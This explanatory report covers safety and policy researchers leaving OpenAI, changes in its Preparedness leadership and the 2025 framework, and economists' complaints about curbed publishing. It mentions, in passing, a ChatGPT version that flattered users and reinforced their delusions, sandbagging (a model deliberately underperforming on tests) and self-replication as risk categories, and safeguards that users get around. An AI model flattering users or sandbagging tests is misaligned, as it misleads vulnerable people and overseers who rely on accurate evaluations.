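Adler had seen a small version of the race when he worked on product rules. If another developer allowed a use of AI without some safeguard, OpenAI's staff considered that when deciding whether to allow it too. They could argue that their decision would add little harm, since customers could already go elsewhere. Adler found this reasonable in a single case, but if every company argued the same way, standards would keep falling.

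He thought OpenAI's leaders were right that they could not easily coordinate with their rivals, and that at least some of them would prefer to act more cautiously. He wanted AI companies to admit that they were taking serious risks because they felt unable to stop. Since careful testing put a company at a disadvantage, he suggested a minimum testing period for everyone. Like Brundage, he also wanted outsiders to check companies' safety practices.

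OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 weakens the excuse that competition leaves companies no choice but to keep pace. The bill would also have bound its large American competitors, so a company that wanted to slow down but feared falling behind had a reason to support it. OpenAI could still have sincerely objected to regulation by individual states, and the bill would not have ended competition with China.

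Adler kept up both lines of criticism after leaving. In an October 2025 New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe but that it had a record of ignoring well-known risks. That spring, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested the model for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though Adler estimated that such a test cost less than $10 in computing power. He asked OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks and to prove that it was ready to allow erotic content for adults. He also accused Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI of delaying, breaking or weakening safety commitments of their own.

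By September 2025 he was an independent researcher on AGI readiness and was writing a newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about testing AI models (Frazier and Adler, 2025).

### The court brief and OpenAI's reply

On April 11, 2025, Ngo, Campbell and Adler were among twelve former employees who asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They opposed a plan to restructure the business, arguing that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). The court later refused to accept the brief.

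OpenAI replied, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It said it was turning its existing for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, and xAI had the same structure.

Adler thought this missed the point, because the nonprofit could survive, and even be rich, without controlling the business. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the real question was whether the people governing such an important technology would answer to humanity or to shareholders. He also signed an open letter against the plan later in April, Fortune reported. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

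The brief is weak evidence of why the three resigned. They signed it more than four months after leaving, and none had mentioned the restructuring when announcing their departures. OpenAI issued its statement in response to the brief, and the articles by Nolan, Transformer and Data Center Dynamics contain no comment from the company on the resignations of Adler and Ngo.

Most of the twelve had worked on safety, alignment or policy. They included Girish Sastry and Neil Chowdhury. Goldman does not say when those two left, so the available sources do not show whether other governance staff resigned in the same months.

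### How their reasons compare

| | A particular event | OpenAI | The whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Unspecified events since late 2023 | Distrust of its leaders | The difficulty of making AGI go well |
| Campbell | Brundage's exit and the closure of AGI Readiness | Unspecified shifts and the loss of colleagues | None stated |
| Adler | None stated | None stated when he announced his exit | The race to AGI, which he did not call his reason for leaving |

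OpenAI could have done the most to address Campbell's reasons for leaving. It could have kept a team for her kind of research, though she might still have left because of her wider doubts. Ngo needed answers about the past year and leaders he could trust, which a new team would not have given him. OpenAI could have done less about Adler's fears. It could have supported stronger regulation, but it could not have ended the AI race alone.

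Their exits were also connected. Brundage, who left partly to gain independence and publish more freely, had worked closely with all three. Data Center Dynamics reported that Ngo said he was following Brundage, which may mean only that Ngo left soon afterward. Only Campbell clearly gave Brundage's exit as a reason for leaving. She and Adler had also run the dangerous-capability tests together, and both had left by December.

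## Senior safety researchers who joined Anthropic and Thinking Machines

Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler all went into nonprofit or independent work after OpenAI, but two of the company's most senior safety researchers went to competitors. John Schulman, the head of alignment science, left for Anthropic in August 2024, two months before Brundage resigned. Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, left that November. In February 2025 both helped found Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Neither criticized OpenAI when they left. Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026.

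### John Schulman

Schulman had been at OpenAI since 2015, as a member of its founding team. He helped lead post-training, in which developers teach a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text to follow instructions. His team did this for the models in ChatGPT and the API, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'*. In *ChatGPT creator quits OpenAI to join arch rival AI startup Anthropic*, Cuthbertson (2024) said he led the creation of ChatGPT.

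In June 2024, OpenAI announced that John Schulman, then its head of alignment science, would join its Safety and Security Committee, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Says He Will Move To Anthropic*. He left OpenAI about two months later.

Schulman announced his exit on the evening of Monday, August 5, by posting a note to his colleagues on X, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. He wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to "hands-on technical work". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) reported that he hoped to "gain new perspectives" at Anthropic and work with people deeply engaged in the subjects that interested him most.

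Schulman seems to have expected people to read this as a complaint. He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving OpenAI. "On the contrary," he added, "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area." Fortune (2024) also quoted him expressing confidence in the company.

Much of the press still treated his exit as part of a series of departures. Harrison Dupré's article in Futurism began, "Another AI safety scientist has left OpenAI." OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team in May, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, had gone to Anthropic the same month. Schulman's exit also left only three cofounders at OpenAI: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) noted that Brockman announced a long leave a few hours later.

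Schulman can fairly be counted among the safety researchers OpenAI lost in 2024, as Goldman did that August, but he was less clearly a protester. Leike, who went to the same company, said that safety had lost out to products at OpenAI, while Schulman said that its leaders were investing in alignment. Schulman was also freer to complain than people who had left earlier, because OpenAI had stopped threatening the equity of those who criticized it. If he had only wanted to avoid a fight, he could have said nothing about the leadership rather than defending it.

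Schulman's note may not be entirely frank, since people are usually polite in farewell messages and he was leaving a company he had helped to start. His choice of Anthropic also suggests that he thought he could do the work he wanted better there, but he could have preferred its alignment team without thinking OpenAI was reckless.

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. Fortune (2025) reported in February, citing two people with firsthand knowledge, that he was joining Murati's startup, which had not yet announced a name or a clear product direction. Schulman did not reply to a request for comment, and the startup declined to comment.

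He said he went to Anthropic for the kind of work he wanted to do and the people he wanted to do it with. Leaving so soon for a company that had not said what it would make fits those reasons better than it fits a move made mainly out of distrust of OpenAI on safety. He did not explain why he left Anthropic, so this is only a guess.

### Lilian Weng

Weng joined OpenAI around 2018 and began in robotics. She worked on Dactyl, a project that taught a humanlike robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained the hand entirely in simulation, randomly varying the simulated conditions so that it could handle a real cube.

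Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), a Chinese article on her career, describes how she moved from there into safety. From 2021 she led an applied research team that worked on releasing language models safely. The team built data for testing how models handled harmful content, software to detect it, and methods for reducing unsafe answers. After OpenAI released GPT-4, she took charge of combining its safety work under Safety Systems.

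Weng became vice president of research and safety in August 2024, the month Schulman left. By November, Safety Systems had more than 80 people, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Kokotajlo's much lower count in August covered a narrower group.

Weng announced her resignation on November 8, and her last day was November 15. She wrote on X that after seven years at the company she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". AiNews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* reported that she was proud of the Safety Systems team and had "extremely high confidence that the team will continue thriving". She did not say where she was going. OpenAI thanked her and said it was working on a plan to fill her role.

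Weng revealed even less than Schulman. She stated no disagreement with OpenAI over its direction in her note, and Huxiu concludes that she had none. The note does not establish that, because someone with private doubts and many friends at the company might also have stated no disagreement.

OpenAI lost the heads of alignment science and Safety Systems in little more than three months. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research teams depend on trust and on knowledge built up over years, so frequent exits can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. Friendly resignations can be as disruptive as angry ones. Weng's team may, however, have been strong enough to carry on without her, as she said.

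### Others who went to Anthropic

Leike is the clearest example of a researcher who both criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and joined a rival. Todor Markov, who gave the declaration against Altman in Musk's lawsuit, also went to Anthropic, but his complaint was about Altman's honesty and does not show why he chose Anthropic.

At least three people with safety or alignment backgrounds left OpenAI for Anthropic within about a year, and they said very different things about OpenAI. Someone's move to Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of OpenAI.

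Staff have continued to move between OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy at OpenAI, joined Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team.

### What a rival could offer

Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from Amazon and other backers by the time Schulman joined, SiliconANGLE reported, so it could pay for expensive research and the people to do it. Leike already worked there. The terms of Schulman's job are not public, but he said he wanted to do hands-on research with colleagues who shared his interests.

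Thinking Machines could offer the chance to start a company, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could. Murati had left OpenAI in autumn 2024, around the same time as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph. In February 2025 she founded the startup with Schulman, Weng, Zoph, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*. Schulman and Weng would work with people they knew from OpenAI and help decide from the beginning what the company researched.

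They also stood to become very rich. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion before the investment, according to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026). That made the company worth $10 billion afterward, so a founder's 1% stake would have been worth $100 million on paper. Neither Schulman nor Weng gave money as a reason for leaving OpenAI, but people rarely do in farewell notes.

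Axios found similar motives across the industry in the summer of 2026. Some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company went public. Others feared that AI would soon automate much of their work and wanted to use their bargaining power while they still had it. One person told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried about new employees coming for the money rather than the mission. But researchers also cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical ideas. A recruiter also cited "some ego about changing the world".

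This describes the market two years after Schulman left OpenAI, so it is better evidence about Weng's return than about Schulman's exit. It still shows how often leading researchers change companies without any safety dispute. In July 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Meta spent heavily on well-known researchers and quickly lost several, some to OpenAI.

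Safety researchers have the same opportunities as their colleagues, so some would have left OpenAI even if they had been happy with its safety work. A list of names cannot show how many, and a better test would compare the rate at which safety staff left with the rate for OpenAI's other researchers of similar seniority.

### Who went back to OpenAI

Thinking Machines had trouble keeping its founders. In January 2026 Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI with another researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) described some of the disadvantages young research companies like Thinking Machines faced. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could get enormous amounts of computing power from their own data centers or through deals with cloud providers, and their large orders made them priority customers for Nvidia's chips. A startup needed fewer chips but might still struggle to get them. Thinking Machines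 had released only one product and had said little about how it would make money.

Weng left in late July. In a letter to her colleagues, she wrote that the "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She did not name an illness. She was not giving up research, but she hoped her next job would not be as a cofounder.

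Within about two days of Weng's letter, OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back. (Huxiu dates the letter to July 27 and Constantin to July 28.) Moving so soon after a letter about exhaustion makes more sense given that a cofounder is responsible for the whole company and Weng had asked for a narrower job. Axios suggests that many AI founders are more researchers than entrepreneurs at heart, which seems to fit her.

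She now leads a research team at OpenAI whose work includes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Huxiu reports that she had already become interested in this subject at Thinking Machines. The work was well advanced when she arrived. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, by OpenAI's measure, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work in its research organization for every day worked by a person. OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aimed to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

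Weng's return makes it less likely that she left in 2024 because she seriously objected to how OpenAI handled safety. People who fear that a company is careless do not usually go back to help it automate AI research, which many safety researchers consider especially dangerous. But she was away for 20 months, and she or OpenAI could have changed in that time.

It is also unclear how much of her new job concerns safety. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's description of the role covers support for research and does not mention safety. She spent years running the company's safety work, so she would be well placed to ask for the analysis of self-improving AI that Adler had found missing.

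Schulman has stayed at Thinking Machines. After Weng left, he and Murati were the only two of its six founders still there, and 13 of the 42 original staff had also gone. In September 2026 he discussed self-improving AI with two other researchers in a podcast episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He was by then the company's chief scientist, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese article about the conversation.

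Schulman was still thinking about alignment. He argued that even if AI did all the technical work, people would have to decide what they wanted from it, which he called the first part of alignment. His example was post-training, his old field at OpenAI, which needs large teams because people have to judge how a model should behave in many situations. He thought current models still lacked good judgment in research and engineering, but he expected AI to surpass the best human experts at every intellectual task that can be done on a computer, perhaps in as little as three or four years.

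## Changes at the head of Preparedness from July 2024 to February 2026

In July 2024, Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, which tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, from Aleksander Mądry, who moved to another job at the company. Weng resigned from OpenAI in November 2024, and Candela had also moved to another job there by April 2025. The post then had no permanent holder until OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

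### Aleksander Mądry

Aleksandr Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, set up the Preparedness team in 2023, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In mid-July 2024 OpenAI told staff that he was moving to another role in its research organization. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the new job concerned AI reasoning.

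Sam Altman wrote on X that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project, and a spokesperson said Mądry would have a bigger role in research, according to Reuters (2024). In a post that Verdict quoted, Altman added that Candela and Weng were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". Both outlets described the handover as temporary, but Mądry did not return to the job.

Less than a week after OpenAI decided to reassign Mądry, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman asking him to explain by August 13 how the company was meeting its public safety commitments. The letter could have prompted the reassignment only if OpenAI knew it was coming. OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still do core safety work. CNBC's article includes no comment from him.

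### Joaquin Quiñonero Candela

Candela had spent ten years at Facebook, where he built a machine learning team that served the whole company, and two at LinkedIn. He had been at OpenAI for at most about six months when he took over Preparedness. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a talk for the company's online community, he said he had joined Safety Systems to study how people interact with AI, and that leading Preparedness was "not on my bingo card". He liked the team's scientific approach. Its staff designed tests to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone create a new bioweapon. Obsolete reported that Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the daily work.

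On April 14, 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team that applied AI to healthcare. OpenAI had not announced the change, and Obsolete called it abrupt.

Candela describes a less sudden change. He had become a manager in 2009 and felt increasingly out of touch with technical work. Late in 2024, as his time at Preparedness was ending, Altman asked whether he wanted a bigger leadership job, and Candela asked to be an intern instead. He spent three months writing code and testing how well models answered real health questions, then became head of recruiting. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* dates his move from the team to July 2025, when he announced the recruiting job, but he had left Preparedness by the end of March.

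He mentioned no disagreement with OpenAI over safety. He was unlikely to raise one at a company recruiting event, but he had given much the same reason on LinkedIn three months earlier.

### Governance without a single head

OpenAI did not immediately name a successor. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" and that several teams now shared testing and safeguards work. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for about two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. She left OpenAI in summer 2026.

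Members of the advisory group served one-year terms and the chair rotated, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. OpenAI had already planned the rotation in 2023. The bigger change was to the Preparedness team. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the team its own duties, such as the monthly risk report. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), omits the team from its section on who decides what. The advisory group and the head of the safety organization oversee the framework.

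This arrangement had the advantage of putting more distance between the people who ran the tests and the people who judged the results, but it left no single person responsible for the whole testing program. OpenAI also did not publish the names of the group's members, so outsiders found it hard to tell who was in charge. That April, for example, The Decoder called Johannes Heidecke the "Chief of Preparedness" when he was head of Safety Systems.

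### What a change of head could disrupt

No head of Preparedness had the power to stop a release, so replacing one did not change who made that decision. Testing also continued. In December 2025, while the post was vacant, OpenAI warned that some of its upcoming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. Mądry and Candela both stayed at the company, where their former colleagues could still consult them. OpenAI said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the second framework and would probably stay involved in the work in some way.

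A change of head is more likely to disrupt the unwritten parts of the work. The head helps choose which dangers to study next, remembers why the team made earlier decisions and takes bad news to executives. Earning enough trust to do that well takes time, and Candela had only about eight months. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, his successors could have run the same tests and had less influence.

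Another former employee told Obsolete that it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. Spreading the work over more teams could have made this worse. OpenAI had also lost experience elsewhere. Of the five staff members named to its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, only Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs there by April 2025. The other three were Mądry, Weng and John Schulman.

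### The second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the new framework on April 15, 2025, shortly after Obsolete asked about Candela. The framework covered "severe harm", which OpenAI defined much like catastrophic risk in the first framework, except that it specified thousands of people killed or gravely injured instead of "many". OpenAI would closely track three categories of risk that met its criteria of being plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

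| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
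| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needed them during development. OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards for Critical models.

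Five other risks became research categories, which OpenAI would study but not yet track as closely. They included a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats into this group, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires classified information.

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying that they had played no operational part in its work. This explanation is odd, because OpenAI could previously release only models rated medium or below.

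#### The release rule

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. This change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI could already release a model that scored high before safeguards if the safeguards brought its score down to medium.

Under the new rule, OpenAI rated what a model could do, and the advisory group separately judged whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI said its earlier method of repeating the same tests with safeguards in place was flawed. This criticism was reasonable, because a model may refuse a tester's question and still answer a user who knows how to get around the refusal. But the new rule also relied more on the group's judgment and less on a score.

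#### Persuasion

The most prominent criticism was that OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion. In 2023 it had planned for models that could sway a national election or convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading this risk was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments.

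OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions across society. It said it would rely on investigating misuse and on its usage policies, which limit political campaigning and lobbying. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion was vaguer than a cyberattack and hard to test before release.

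OpenAI's argument is stronger for election propaganda than for the harm Radsch described. A company can ban political campaigns from using its model, but a usage policy does little to protect someone misled by the model's own answers in a private conversation.

#### Rivals and weaker promises

Critics also disliked a clause that allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said it meant that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under these conditions, OpenAI could not simply copy a careless competitor. But OpenAI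 itself would decide whether the conditions were met, and it might not know much about the rival's safeguards.

Steven Adler was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In 2023 the company had promised to test versions of a model trained for particular kinds of misuse. The update limited this to cases where the threat required it, such as when OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. OpenAI would still test versions that rarely refuse requests. Those tests give some idea of what a determined attacker could achieve but may miss abilities that extra training would bring out.

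OpenAI weakened other promises that attracted less attention. The first framework called for independent audits of OpenAI's risk tests and for safety drills at least once a year. Under the second, OpenAI would bring in outside testers if it thought a release warranted them and they were available. It also gave drills a lower priority than continuous red teaming.

The threshold for Critical fell in cybersecurity and rose in AI research. In cybersecurity, a model had once needed to break into "all software projects", but breaking into "many" well-defended critical systems was now enough. In AI research, OpenAI's earlier example of a Critical model could find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency by itself. The new threshold, speeding up progress fivefold for months, was far higher.

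#### Faster testing

The new framework relied more on automated tests, backed by slower studies with human experts, because OpenAI was releasing models more often. The Financial Times had reported the week before that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair", and Heidecke said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automation can save time without making a test worse, but experts may still need weeks to find a danger that nobody thought to test for.

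In May 2026, the 2025 framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*.

### Dylan Scandinaro

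OpenAI's listing for a new head of Preparedness, *Head of Preparedness* (2025), appeared on a job site on December 18, 2025. Altman promoted the search on X on December 27, writing, "This will be a stressful job." The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025).

The new head would lead a "small, high-impact team" within Safety Systems and be directly responsible for tests, threat models and safeguards. OpenAI also wanted this person to develop the framework further and make sure test results influenced release decisions, but the advertisement did not offer the power to block a release. Applicants needed deep technical knowledge and had to be comfortable making high-stakes judgments under uncertainty.

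OpenAI had spread this work over several teams in April and now wanted one person to be responsible for it again. It explained in the advertisement that it expected its models to become more capable and its safeguards more complex. The earlier arrangement may have worked badly, but the company did not say so.

Altman wanted someone who could help defenders use AI for cybersecurity without helping attackers, manage the release of biological capabilities, and make it safe to run systems that improve themselves. These aims closely match the framework's three tracked categories. Rogelberg reported that Altman also mentioned users' mental health, which was not one of those categories. By then, OpenAI was facing several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

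Altman announced on February 3, 2026, that Scandinaro had been hired as head of Preparedness. Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026). Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and wrote that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and that Scandinaro had a difficult job ahead.

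In his own post, Scandinaro acknowledged AI's great potential benefits but warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He wrote that there was a lot of work to do "and not much time to do it!" About six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, but OpenAI denied it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

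## Economists who left over what the company would publish

In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two economic researchers had left OpenAI amid complaints that their team was drifting from research toward advocacy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarized the report. The team had belonged to AGI Readiness until autumn 2024, when it moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. WIRED named only one of the researchers who left, Tom Cunningham, who had resigned in September 2025, a month before OpenAI's recapitalization.

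### Who left

Cunningham has a doctorate from the London School of Economics and had worked at Facebook and Twitter. He joined OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023 and moved to economic research in 2024, according to the résumé on his website. He had studied AI's economic effects since mid-2024, so he had probably seen the team before and after Chatterji took charge.

Cunningham explained his departure in a farewell message to colleagues. According to eWeek, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", the only phrase eWeek quotes from the message. Other outlets made the message sound harsher. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes the team as already "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*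 changes "advocacy" to "propaganda". Neither "propaganda" nor "hiding the truth" appears in the words quoted from Cunningham.

WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team, who remains anonymous, had left in recent months. Landymore adds that four sources connected the two exits to frustration over publishing. The second person's motive is known only from others' accounts to a reporter, and the person's job, exact leaving date and next employer are not on public record. Zoë Hitzig, another economist at OpenAI, resigned later over advertising in ChatGPT.

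### What the sources alleged

The sources said OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as replacing jobs, and preferred to publicize good news. The good news included a finding that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. An economist who previously worked with the company told WIRED that it increasingly published work glorifying its own technology.

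None of the three accounts identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked or the person who blocked it. "Guarded" could mean that the company rejected finished papers, reviewed them slowly, asked for gentler wording or steered people toward other subjects. A year earlier, Miles Brundage had said in equally general terms that OpenAI's publishing constraints had become too much for him. His complaint makes the economists' account more believable, because he worked on different subjects and spoke under his own name.

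Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo. Lehane had worked for President Bill Clinton, Airbnb and Coinbase, and had a reputation as an expert in damage control. An executive responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments was therefore overseeing research that could strain those relations. The economists had good reason to worry about interference, though this does not show that Lehane ever changed or stopped a paper.

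The chief economist's job involved more than research from the beginning. When OpenAI (2024) announced Chatterji's appointment, it said he would study AI's economic effects and also make sure its benefits were widely distributed.

OpenAI had an interest in favorable results because it was raising and spending enormous sums on the promise of AI. Gloomy forecasts were also politically risky. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

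### How OpenAI replied

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's complaint in an internal Slack message soon after Cunningham left. In the message, which WIRED saw, Kwon said he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects. But he said OpenAI was both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

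Kwon is right that a company whose product puts people out of work owes them more than an accurate paper about it. But someone has to measure the harm before anyone can design a good remedy, and OpenAI cannot supply most of the remedies. Governments run schools and unemployment insurance, and they need to know about likely job losses even when OpenAI has no solution to offer. Kwon's argument is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to do more than publish, but not to publish less. The quoted parts of his message don't show whether he wanted solutions in addition to difficult findings or expected researchers to have a solution before they published.

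In a September 2025 policy paper on jobs, OpenAI (2025) had already promised AI training for workers including shop staff, tradespeople, local government employees and software engineers. The company said it could not predict "X jobs by Y date" but could provide excellent training. That is reasonable, but without some forecast it is hard to know how many people need retraining, or whether the jobs they train for will last.

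Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company suppressed research. He told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. The expansion does not rule out suppression, because a larger team can still face tighter limits on particular subjects. Readers can compare his description of the team's research with what it published.

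The accounts in eWeek, Gizmodo and Futurism include no reply from Chatterji. He came closest to replying in April 2026, in his introduction to a report on jobs. He wrote that economists had to avoid both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact", and that his team's role was to find out where the economy was changing and share the data widely. He also called the transition to AI "a force we can shape, not simply observe", which is close to Kwon's argument.

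### What the team published up to autumn 2025

OpenAI was interested in AI's economic effects well before Chatterji arrived. In March 2022 it published *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models*, which invited outside researchers to help study Codex, an early programming model. Codex could solve only 28.8% of a sample of coding problems, but the agenda covered its possible effects on individuals, companies and society. OpenAI researchers later co-wrote a widely used study of how much of each occupation's work language models could do.

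Two large studies came out in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. He co-wrote the first, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), with Hitzig and others. They used software to sort a sample of conversations by topic, and no researcher read the messages. A Harvard summary gives the sample size as about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025, while OpenAI's announcement gives 1.5 million.

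By July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT created economic value by helping people make decisions, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge.

Landymore treats this paper as an example of suspiciously positive research. Cunningham's name on it suggests that he was willing to endorse its results, though he could still have objected to how OpenAI promoted them or treated other work.

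The promotion went further than the evidence. In October, Chatterji cited the research at a conference, and Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) reported that OpenAI's researchers saw ChatGPT as improving jobs more than replacing them. But a count of what people ask a chatbot cannot show this. If ChatGPT helps an analyst make decisions twice as fast, the employer may need one analyst instead of two. The study also covered only the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it would have missed companies that automate work by building OpenAI's models into their own software.

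The second study was GDPval, a test of whether AI models can do professional work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, OpenAI's economists identified the tasks that take up the most time in 44 occupations chosen for their large contribution to the US economy. They turned these into 1,320 test tasks.

GDPval suggests that not all of the research OpenAI published was comforting. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 429* that models were already "extremely close" to fitting into the jobs it covers as people do, and would soon be better than many people at the tasks. He expected "extremely strange things" to happen to the economy as a result. Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, so he had no reason to repeat OpenAI's marketing. Still, even if a high GDPval score alarms employees, it is good publicity for a company that sells AI to their employers.

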